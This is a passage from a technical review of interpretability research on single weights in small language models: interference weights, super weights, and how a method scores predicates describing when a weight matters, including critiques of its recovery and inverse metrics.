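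The simplest estimate is the weight's magnitude, which requires no text and no calculation but leaves out the channel value h. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared ways of choosing which weights to delete from existing language models. Deleting the smallest weights routinely gave the worst predictions, while most models pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda predicted nearly as well as the originals. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input, so even a crude allowance for h seems to help a lot. However, pruning with Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity, which rises with the loss, from 19.93 to 85.68.

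Choosing which weights to delete by their magnitude works much better when training continues after the deletions, because the remaining weights can adapt. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work that removed about 90% of the weights in vision models this way without loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues' sparse training also relies on this adaptation. In a finished model, the remaining weights can't adapt, and a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect.

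### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Anthropic's one-layer transformer is small enough to test these ideas in detail. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a simpler case, a toy network trained to imitate a larger, sparse one. Because they knew the larger network, they could check which of the toy network's connections belonged to it, and they found that a connection's effect on the loss predicted this. Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same approach would work in a model trained on real text, where the correct connections are unknown.

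The virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' study connect input tokens and positions, output tokens, and 4,096 features. The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs with units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Some virtual weights go directly to an output token, some go to a feature, some pass through attention, and some determine where attention goes. The model has no normalization, so multiplying its matrices together gives these connections exactly. The researchers add a separate correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

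#### Two scores for each connection

Effectiveness estimates how far a connection moves the predictions. For a connection of strength w to an output token j, it is

½ · w² · E[ s² · p_j(1 − p_j) ]

where s is the value of the unit at the other end and E is the average over the text. This is the earlier KL formula with δ = s·w. The average doesn't contain w, so one pass through 537 million tokens is enough to score all the connections of this type. For connections to a feature, Turner and colleagues avoid the problem with switched-off neurons by working out exactly what the feature's value would be without the connection. They use the approximation only from there to the output.

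Helpfulness is the average loss change when the connection is gone. For a connection to an output token, this also has an exact formula. At a single position, the loss changes by

ln( 1 − p_j(1 − e^(−s·w)) ) + s·w · [j comes next]

where the bracket is 1 if token j really does come next and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is negative for a connection that raises the token's score, because removing it frees up probability for the other tokens. The second is the price of removing it when the token was correct.

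The training text never contains "IN" followed by "utions", so the second term never applies to the connection between them, and removing that connection improves the predictions, though perhaps only slightly. With an invented strength of 3 and a probability of 0.001 for "utions", removing it would lower the loss by about 0.00095 after each "IN". If "utions" came next once in 3,000 cases, removing the connection would leave the average loss roughly unchanged.

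Turner and colleagues found the connection from "IN" to "utions" while examining how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the right token is "E". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. All three also give "E" a fairly high score, and it has the highest total. The scores for the strange tokens mostly cancel out. As a result, the connection to "utions", despite its size, is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective ones from "IN". When the connections are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters.

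#### When size misleads

A connection's size is sometimes a good guide to its effect. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest connections promote the pieces of Chinese characters likely to come next. But another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, and its largest connections promote Arabic script. Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones near the top.

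A third feature responds to new lines in repeated blocks of code, such as lists of declarations. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, for no obvious reason. They barely matter, because position also reaches the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect, and the two add up to roughly a constant. The inputs with the most effect are negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. The feature receives similar amounts of input through attention at new lines and at blank tokens, but the negative connections suppress it at blank tokens, so it responds mainly to new lines.

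Turner and colleagues measured how helpful each of 1,111 connections was over a billion tokens. The connections with the weakest effects were neither noticeably helpful nor noticeably harmful. Those with middling effects were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those with the strongest effects were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the strongest helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This makes sense because training reduces the model's loss and would tend to correct a harmful connection with a strong effect.

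#### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the cross-entropy loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 0.0702 |

The summary rounds the last two figures to 0.01 and 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. These tests remove millions of connections at once, so the figures are not sums of the effects of removing each connection alone.

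The results are less encouraging than they look, because the model started with so many virtual weights. The deepest of these cuts left 15% of them, or about 50 million, which is still some 17 times the number of weights the transformer stores. When Turner and colleagues cut the virtual weights to about the number of stored ones, the model performed much worse.

The helpfulness measurements give no reason to expect that ranking the virtual weights another way would work much better. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, but Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. They conclude that the units themselves are the obstacle, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if described with different units.

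These findings come from one very small model, and nobody can edit a virtual weight on its own. But the connection between "IN" and "utions" raises a question about single weights in any model, which is whether describing when a weight matters shows that it helps the model. A function that is true when the current token is "IN" would be a short, accurate description of when this connection matters, yet the connection only does harm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sort their weights by the absolute value of ΔCE, which treats helpful and harmful weights alike, so a weight can pass their test without being useful to the model.

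### Super weights in large dense models

Ordinary language models contain a few weights with much larger effects. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero leaves the model unable to write coherent text. This weight, which they call a super weight, connects neuron 7003 in one of the first layers to residual channel 3968, so it is an output weight of the MLP, unlike the input weights discussed above.

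They also removed the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of them larger than the super weight, and kept the super weight in place. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so one can convert their results on a collection of Wikipedia articles into loss changes:

| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Loss change (nats) | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | – | 70.1% |
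| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 0.07 | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 5.36 | 35.1% |

A loss change of 5.36 is more than 5,000 times 0.001, the upper end of the range in the four small models.

The super weight has this effect because its input is also extremely large. At one position in the text, neuron 7003 has an unusually high activation, and multiplying it by the super weight puts an enormous value into channel 3968. The residual stream carries that value through the later layers. Removing the super weight shrinks the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

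Most of the damage seems to be a shift towards common words and punctuation. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the ablated model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues find super weights by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where both the input and the output of this matrix have an extreme value. They found one to six in each model they listed. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the listed weights from five of these models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. They then removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, which had no effect.

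Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that some language models have no super weights. But they chose the weights in the second group by magnitude and never looked for extreme activations in those models, so they could have missed super weights there. Even in Llama-7B, the super weight isn't the largest weight. The experiment does show that magnitude is a poor way to look for super weights.

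*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the enormous values to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, in several Llama and Qwen models. When the input to such a block points in one particular direction, the block amplifies it enormously, partly because a few of the block's output weights are unusually large. Blocks near the end of the network cancel the resulting value by adding almost exactly its opposite. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) attributes the same phenomenon to "super neurons". Its example, neuron 7890 in layer 1, has the same layer and number as the neuron that feeds the super weight Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B.

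Tokens with these values often become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the MLP's output at the first token, in the layers where the enormous values arise, makes the sinks disappear. This would help explain how one weight can affect so much text, since later tokens in every passage attend to the sink.

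These results don't show that a good language model needs super weights. Sun and colleagues report that arranging the normalization steps differently can suppress the enormous values without making the predictions worse. A model trained in the usual way comes to depend on those values. An ablation measures only that dependence, so it can't show whether another model would have needed the weight.

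A super weight would also do badly in the study of sparse models, despite its huge effect. Removing it seems to disturb predictions in nearly any text, so an accurate description of when it matters would be close to "always". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject descriptions that are true at more than half of all positions. They look for weights whose effects are large enough to measure and limited to contexts that a short function can identify.

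## Writing a short description of when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write these functions. For each weight, they take the positions that make up 90% of the total KL divergence and extract the text from eight tokens before each one to eight tokens after. They give Gemini these snippets and ask for a Python function that returns true at such positions, along with a one-line description in English. The function, which they call a predicate, takes a list of tokens and a position as input.

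For W_in[690, 1203], the weight in block 6 of the code model, the language model wrote:

```
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

Here `strip()` removes any spaces around the token. The English description is "Import or From keywords".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a single answer from a language model too unreliable to decide whether a weight can be described, because the answer can change each time. They collect 100 candidate descriptions for each weight, since collecting more brought little improvement. They reject candidates that are never true or are true at more than half of all positions, and score the rest by how much of the weight's effect on the loss comes from the positions they pick out. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the description. Each score takes two more runs of the transformer, so one weight can need 200 runs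 in addition to the original ablation. The researchers don't edit the code, though they sometimes find small errors in it.

The snippets contain eight tokens the model has not yet seen when it makes its prediction. These tokens may help show what kind of text surrounds the position, but a predicate that tests them uses information that can't influence what the weight does there. Because the loss depends on the next token, a predicate that checked that token could score well just by picking the positions where the weight happened to help.

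### Code compared with sentences

Anyone can run a predicate on new text and get the same answer. With an English description such as "this weight matters in import statements", people could disagree about whether it covers, for instance, an import statement inside a comment. Studies that describe parts of a model in English usually have a second language model judge where the description applies. In this pipeline, the language model only proposes predicates, and the transformer's loss determines which one is best. If the language model misreads the snippets, its predicate should get a low score.

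The English descriptions get no such test, and some are misleading. One is "next token is an inflectional suffix", but its code checks whether the current token is "ed", "ing", "s", "es" or "ly". A weight in Pythia-70m is described as "technical and structured delimiters", but its predicate checks for a backslash, an opening brace, a full stop, a quotation mark or a comma, and the example text is ordinary prose. For a weight in Drori's dense model, the language model wrote "conjunction suppression at boundary". The predicate only checks for punctuation such as a comma, so a good score would not show that the weight suppresses conjunctions. Even "Import or From keywords" is slightly inaccurate. The example text for that weight contains `absolute_import`, where "import" is part of a name, and the function returns true there too as long as "import" is a separate token.

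Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, make a similar case for code, using attention heads. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head's attention goes and asked for a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. They then showed it some of the program's best and worst results and had it revise the program once. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. They then matched each head with the best program from the whole collection. In the three models that process text from left to right, the average overlap between predicted and real attention ranged from 69% in GPT-2 Small to 79% in Llama-3B.

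Unlike a sentence, a program can also replace the head it describes. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity rose by 16% in the best case. This test is easier than it looks, because they replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama-1.1B, deleting the heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so an accurate program can describe a head whose removal hardly affects the model.

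Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's predicates can't directly test a word's meaning, such as whether it refers to a person. They can check a list of names and words such as "girl" and "teacher", but the list will miss names that weren't in the snippets and will match "Rose" even when it means the flower. They also have trouble with the structure of a longer text, such as whether a token is the subject of its sentence or is inside a code function that began thirty lines earlier.

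This second limit comes more from how the language model uses Python than from Python itself. A function that received a whole file could read it from the top and track every open bracket, but the language model receives only short snippets and writes short functions in response.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) introduces a notation that can express some kinds of meaning. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category, such as colours. Users can combine these into sequences or restrict them to a context such as politics. For example, two fields in a row can describe a political title followed by a surname. Boggust and colleagues found these descriptions about as accurate as English ones and much shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for one of the two standard methods they tested.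 But GPT-4o-mini has to decide what counts as a surname or a political context, so the notation lacks the main advantage of a Python predicate.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest extending their predicates with information from a parser or with learned probes. A parser follows fixed rules, so the description would stay exact. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. It could detect whether a word refers to a person, but the description would then depend on another trained model.

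### What the predicates look like

Most of the predicates look up a single token. They check whether it is a digit, for example, or a lowercase fragment from the middle of a word. A smaller number also check a neighbouring token, as in this condition for a word that follows a quotation mark:

```
tokens[pos-1] == '"' and tokens[pos].isalpha()
```

Even the longer predicates rarely involve more than two or three adjacent tokens. The functions are about the same length for Drori's sparse and dense models:

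| Model | Median length (characters) | Middle half of lengths | Median lines in the function body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao code model | 186 | 143–244 | 4 |
| Drori, sparse | 162 | 131–227 | 2 |
| Drori, dense | 164 | 133–208 | 2 |
| Pythia-70m | 229 | 166–272 | 4 |

Pythia-70m has the longest predicates, yet its weights do worst in the study. So if weights in sparse models are easier to describe, longer predicates aren't the reason.

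The predicates refer only to nearby text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider this consistent with individual weights responding to local context, even when the circuits they belong to use wider context. They may be right, but the predicates take the same forms in the dense models, where few of them hold up, so the forms may partly reflect what a language model tends to write when it is given 17 tokens at a time.

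A short predicate doesn't have to express a single idea either. One predicate checks whether the token is "th", "ode" or "b". In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter English labels for parts of larger models, and told it to give a list of unrelated words the lowest mark for specificity. But in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, such a list does as well as any other predicate if it picks the right positions. A weight that serves three unrelated purposes because of superposition could pass if its predicate listed all three triggers.

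### A weight that depends on earlier tokens

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested how much the form of the predicate matters, using a weight from the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in the code model. This weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while it is still inside a string. A perfect predicate scores 1, and the study requires at least 0.75. The best predicate that could test only the current token scored −0.98, but the best one that could also test tokens up to eight positions back scored +0.83.

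The current token isn't enough because the same character opens and closes a string. In `print("a", "b")`, the first and third quotation marks open strings and the second and fourth close them, but a function that sees only the quotation mark has to give the same answer for all four. A function that can look back could count the earlier ones. Here is an invented example:

```
def opens_string(tokens, pos):
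    before = tokens[max(0, pos-8):pos]
    return tokens[pos] == '"' and before.count('"') % 2 == 0
```

If each quotation mark is its own token, this function is true at the first and third and false at the other two. It fails when a string contains eight or more tokens, because the opening quotation mark is then too far back to be counted. Something similar may explain why the real predicate scored 0.83 instead of 1.

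The difference between the two scores exaggerates how much looking back helps. A function that tests only the current token could score about 0 by being true only at some rare token where the weight has no effect, because restoring the weight there changes nothing. So −0.98 is the best score among the functions of this kind that the language model wrote, not the best possible. For a weight that helps the model overall, a score this low means roughly that restoring the weight only where the function is true leaves the predictions worse than removing it everywhere. The weight probably helps at some occurrences of a token and hurts at other occurrences of the same token.

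The experiment still shows that a weight can fail because of the rules for writing predicates. If predicates could use only the current token, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim would have classed this weight as uninterpretable. Eight tokens of context were enough here, but a weight that depends on a bracket opened fifty tokens earlier could fail in the same way. The score doesn't show whether a weight classed as uninterpretable has no simple pattern, has a pattern that the predicates can't express, or has one that the language model missed in 100 attempts. The weight may also have too little effect to measure.

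Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore call their rates a lower bound on what the method could find. They don't estimate how many failed weights would pass with a richer set of predicates, and that number can't be estimated from one weight in a circuit already known to depend on context. But a more complicated function could pass by listing the exact surroundings of every affected position in the text, without describing anything general. Testing on new text therefore becomes more important as the functions become more flexible.

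### Automated descriptions of neurons

The method grew out of earlier attempts to describe neurons automatically. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran a large collection of text through a model and picked out the passages where each neuron activated most strongly. They showed these passages to a larger language model, with the neuron's activation at every token, and asked it to describe the neuron in English. To score the description, they had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, then calculated how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

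This simulation takes a lot of compute, so later researchers turned to simpler tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In "detection", a language model reads the description and picks out the texts that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", the model is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the right tokens are marked.

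Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also began to label the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Most of these labels describe when a neuron or feature activates strongly, whereas Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's predicates describe when a weight affects the output. The difference can be large. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on "on" and certain verbs, but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of".

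Golimblevskaia and colleagues also developed WeightLens, which derives feature descriptions from the weights without using a language model to write them. It applies to transcoders, like the one in Turner, Wu and Batson's study. WeightLens compares each feature's input weights with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that match unusually well. It then adds tokens from the descriptions of the earlier features most strongly connected to this one. Finally, it runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

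WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, so it would miss anything like the string-closing weight. Labels based on activations were also poor for the features where WeightLens failed, which suggests that context-dependent features are hard to describe by either method. For these features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through the attention heads, and show a language model only those tokens.

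The sparse code model has labels for its neurons too. In April 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels and visualizations for many models, released a visualizer for the model's MLP layers. It shows which residual channels each neuron reads from and writes to. Lin and colleagues explain in Neuronpedia's newsletter that the usual labelling prompts produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which are useless for a model trained only on code. So they wrote a prompt for Python that gives more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable".

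The positive and negative activations of a neuron in this model can have separate meanings, so Neuronpedia labels them separately. One neuron is strongly positive at the keyword "for" and strongly negative at the built-in function "sorted". Lin and colleagues took their examples from Python files they had simplified, because the comments and variable names contained words the model had not learned. This made the examples easier to interpret, but the labels therefore describe the neurons on tidier code than the CodeParrot text in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study. Lin and colleagues warn that the release has not been fully validated.

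The newsletter also links to Weightpedia, a website where Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim publish visualizations and case studies of individual weights in the same model. Readers can use both sites to compare a neuron's label with descriptions of some of the weights that feed it.

### How reliable automated labels are

Automated labels in English are often wrong. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B against their labels on Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the passages with the highest activations had no coherent pattern in common, so there may have been nothing for a label to describe. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label. These results cover only one layer and one set of features.

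Even where there is a pattern, a label can miss it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to the Dart programming language. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. If a weight had an effect only at "Hates", Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test would reject any predicate that missed that word.

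In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show why descriptions that are too broad can score well. Suppose a neuron activates on pictures of dogs and cats. If one checks only the pictures that activate it, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because they all show animals. Checking only the pictures that fit the description lets descriptions that are too narrow score well, since "dog" does as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues randomly removed correct labels or added wrong ones to test 18 ways of scoring descriptions, and only five reliably gave the altered descriptions a lower score.

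Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's predicates can have the first of these errors. If a weight has an effect only at "import" and "from", a predicate that is true at every Python keyword would score the same as one that is true only at those two, since restoring the weight at the other keywords changes nothing. The limit of half of all positions probably wouldn't exclude the broader predicate. The language model's instructions are also to cover the affected snippets rather than to write an elegant function, which may encourage broad predicates. A weight therefore may not matter everywhere its predicate is true.

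An accurate description may also fit many parts of a model, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls descriptive collision. Hayes and colleagues similarly found that for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, the best-fitting attention program was one Claude had written for a different head. The same predicate can also fit several weights.

A good score doesn't show that the part has learned anything. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label the features of both. The labels often scored about equally well for the trained and random models, although in the smaller models, such as Pythia-70m, the random copies scored lower. Features from the random models tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. This is a concern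 for a study in which most predicates look up a single token. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare sparse models with dense ones, but they don't report results for an untrained sparse model, which would show how often a weight passes the test without training.

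## Scoring a description by restoring the weight only where it applies

If a predicate picks out the positions where a weight matters, removing the weight everywhere else should not change the loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test this by setting the weight to zero everywhere and then restoring it only where the predicate is true. The neuron then receives the usual product of the weight and the channel value at those positions, and nothing through that weight elsewhere. If the loss returns to its original level, the predicate accounts for the weight's whole effect on the loss. They then restore the weight only where the predicate is false.

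### Recovery, inverse and score

Let CE_0 be the original model's loss and ΔCE the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_true is the loss with the weight present only where the predicate is true, and CE_false is the loss with the weight present only where it is false. The scores are

recovery = 1 − (CE_true − CE_0) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_false − CE_0) / ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

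A recovery of 1 means restoring the weight at the predicate's positions returns the loss to its value before the weight was removed, and 0 means restoring it there doesn't change the loss. The inverse is the same measurement with the weight restored at all the other positions instead, so it should be near 0 for a good predicate.

A predicate's coverage is the fraction of positions where it is true. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept only predicates whose coverage is above 0 and at most 0.5. They call a weight interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75, which requires a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. With the predicate for "import" and "from", W_in[690, 1203] has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

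In an invented example, a text has 10,000 positions, and the predicate is true at 200 of them, a coverage of 0.02. Removing the weight raises the summed loss by 6 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) over those 200 positions and lowers it by 1 nat over the other 9,800. Here, removing the weight at one position changes the loss only at that position.

| Where the model has the weight | Change in summed loss (nats) | Change in average loss |
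|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Nowhere | +5 | +0.0005 |
| Only where the predicate is true | −1 | −0.0001 |
| Only where the predicate is false | +6 | +0.0006 |

ΔCE is 0.0005, so recovery is 1 + 0.0001/0.0005, or 1.2. The inverse is 1 − 0.0006/0.0005, or −0.2, and the score is 1.2.

### Why recovery can exceed 1

Recovery exceeds 1 in this example even though there is no measurement error. The weight makes predictions slightly worse outside the predicate's 200 positions, so the model does better with the weight at only those positions than everywhere. Such cases should be common if a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, as Turner, Wu and Batson report in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that recovery can exceed 1 for weights with a very small ΔCE, and they treat those cases as numerically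 unreliable.

In an appendix, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim read a negative inverse as direct evidence that the predicate has found a real, localized effect. But in the example, the negative inverse and the recovery above 1 both come from the same 1 nat, so it is inconsistent to treat one as a warning sign and the other as a good sign. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count a weight whose predicate detects the word "as", with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22, among the strongest for one neuron in Drori's sparse model. Those two numbers could come from noise or from a weight that does harm elsewhere, and telling which would require knowing ΔCE and its uncertainty.

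Scores above 1 also affect which description is chosen, because the procedure keeps the highest-scoring of the 100 candidates and does not cap the score. Suppose the 1 nat in the example comes from 100 of the 300 positions where the weight matters. A predicate that is true at all 300 would score 1.0, lower than one that covers only the other 200. The selection therefore favours predicates that leave out the places where a weight does harm, even though the weight matters there too.

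### Two checks that are almost one

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present recovery and inverse as complementary checks, but in the example the inverse is exactly one minus recovery. They don't derive this relation, but it follows from their definitions whenever removing the weight at a position affects the loss only at that position.

Let G be the total change in loss at the positions where the predicate is true, and H the total at the others. Removing the weight everywhere changes the summed loss by G + H. Restoring it where the predicate is true leaves only H, and restoring it where the predicate is false leaves only G. The number of positions cancels out, so

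recovery = 1 − H / (G + H) = G / (G + H)

inverse = 1 − G / (G + H) = H / (G + H)

Recovery and the inverse add up to 1, so one minus the inverse equals recovery, and taking the smaller of the two does nothing. Adding up the loss changes at the predicate's positions in the original ablation would also give the score, without restoring the weight or doing two extra runs for each candidate.

Recovery and one minus inverse can differ only when removals at different positions interact, so that removing the weight at both positions has a different effect from the sum of the two separate removals. This requires attention to carry the effects of a removal to other positions, but that alone isn't enough. If removing the weight at "from" always adds 0.02 to the loss at "import", regardless of what happens at other positions, both checks count the 0.02 toward "from" and agree.

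Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish between restoring a part in a damaged model, which tests whether the part is sufficient, and damaging it in an intact model, which tests whether it is necessary. Recovery tests sufficiency. One minus inverse tests necessity, because restoring the weight wherever the predicate is false is the same as removing it from the intact model wherever the predicate is true.

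Suppose the weight acts at two positions, only one of which satisfies the predicate, and a later prediction uses the signals from both:

| How the later prediction uses the signals | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If either signal is enough, recovery alone would make the predicate look perfect. The inverse test exposes the problem, because restoring the weight only where the predicate is false can also recover its full effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that sufficiency and necessity usually aren't complements, but their examples involve several components that depend on or replace one another. Here both tests concern one weight at different positions, so their results are less likely to differ.

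The pairs that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim published for individual weights are close to the simple case:

| Weight | Recovery | 1 − inverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, "import" and "from" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Code model, input to a quotation-mark neuron | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Code model, another such input | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Drori's sparse model, "as" | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
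| Drori's sparse model, "would" and "could" | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drori's dense model, punctuation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-70m, punctuation | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

The two numbers differ noticeably only for the dense model's weight. Its recovery is the larger number, which suggests some redundancy between positions, but the weight would pass using either number.

The quotation-mark neurons are in the first layer of the code model, so all the later attention layers could have created interactions, but they created almost none. The two weights from Drori's sparse model are less informative because they may be in its last layer. They are in layer 1, counting from 0, and the circuits in Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) involve only layers 0 and 1. If layer 1 is the last, no attention follows these weights, and the two numbers must agree exactly.

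These seven weights were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often the checks disagree across thousands of weights. Still, a low inverse provides little independent confirmation of a high recovery. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a third figure, labelled "spec", for three of these weights (99%, 86% and 61%). It equals recovery minus inverse, to within rounding, so it adds no evidence.

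### Broad descriptions and chance

A predicate that is always true gets a perfect score of 1. Restoring the weight everywhere gives a recovery of 1, and the inverse is 0 because there are no positions where the predicate is false. According to the paper's list of contributions, the inverse guards against explanations that succeed only by being too broad, but it doesn't exclude this predicate, the broadest possible. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point this out when they introduce the coverage cap, which is the only rule that does exclude it. Below the cap, a predicate can include any number of positions where the weight has no effect without lowering its score.

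In the terms that Oikarinen and colleagues use for neurons, recovery resembles recall, the share of a neuron's active inputs that fit its description. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs that do both by the number that do at least one. For their neuron that responds to dogs and cats, they compare the three on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

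| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out "pet". A similar number would be easy to calculate for weights, because the procedure already lists the positions that make up 90% of the KL divergence. Suppose this list has 200 positions, and a predicate is true at all of them and at 4,800 others. In a text of 10,000 positions, the predicate just meets the coverage cap. If the weight has no effect at the other 4,800 positions, recovery is 1, but the IoU is 200/5,000, or 0.04.

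A predicate can also get a moderately good score by chance. If it is true at a random fraction p of the positions, it captures on average a share p of the loss change, so recovery is about p, the inverse is about 1 − p, and the score is about p. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give this calculation and conclude that chance scores stay at or below 0.5, well under the threshold of 0.75.

The margin over chance depends heavily on coverage. The bar is 37.5 times the chance score for a predicate that is true at 2% of positions, but only 1.5 times for one that is true at half of them. Together, the cap and the bar guarantee only that at least three quarters of the net loss change comes from at most half of the text. They do exclude a weight with the same slight effect everywhere, since no permitted predicate could score above 0.5 for it.

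The chance score is also an average, and the study keeps the best of 100 candidates. Consider a weight whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 nats at 220 positions and lowers it by 0.1 nats at 180, for a net increase of 4 nats. A predicate that is true at a random half of the positions has an expected recovery of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.25, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel and the small remainder depends on which positions the predicate includes. About one such predicate in six would reach 0.75, so around 17 out of 100 would pass.

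This overstates the danger, because a language model's candidate predicates aren't random and many of them probably resemble one another. But when a weight's effects mostly cancel, a high score on the text used to choose the predicate is still weak evidence that the predicate describes the weight. A predicate that scored well by luck should fail on new text, so the study's main results rely on held-out scores.

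### Finding positions by one measure and scoring them by another

The language model's snippets come from the positions with the most KL divergence, but the score depends on the loss, so a predicate can describe the snippets perfectly and still fail. Suppose removing a weight causes a KL divergence of 0.03 at each of 300 commas and 0.01 at each of 100 full stops. The commas account for 9 of the 10 nats, so all the snippets are centred on commas. Suppose also that the loss rises at some commas and falls by the same total at others, but rises by an average of 0.01 at the full stops. The whole net change of 1 nat then comes from the full stops, so the predicate for commas has a recovery of 0. A predicate for full stops would have a recovery of 1, but the snippets wouldn't lead the language model to write it.

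By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's own definition of when a weight matters, the comma predicate is the better description, yet their score would reject it.

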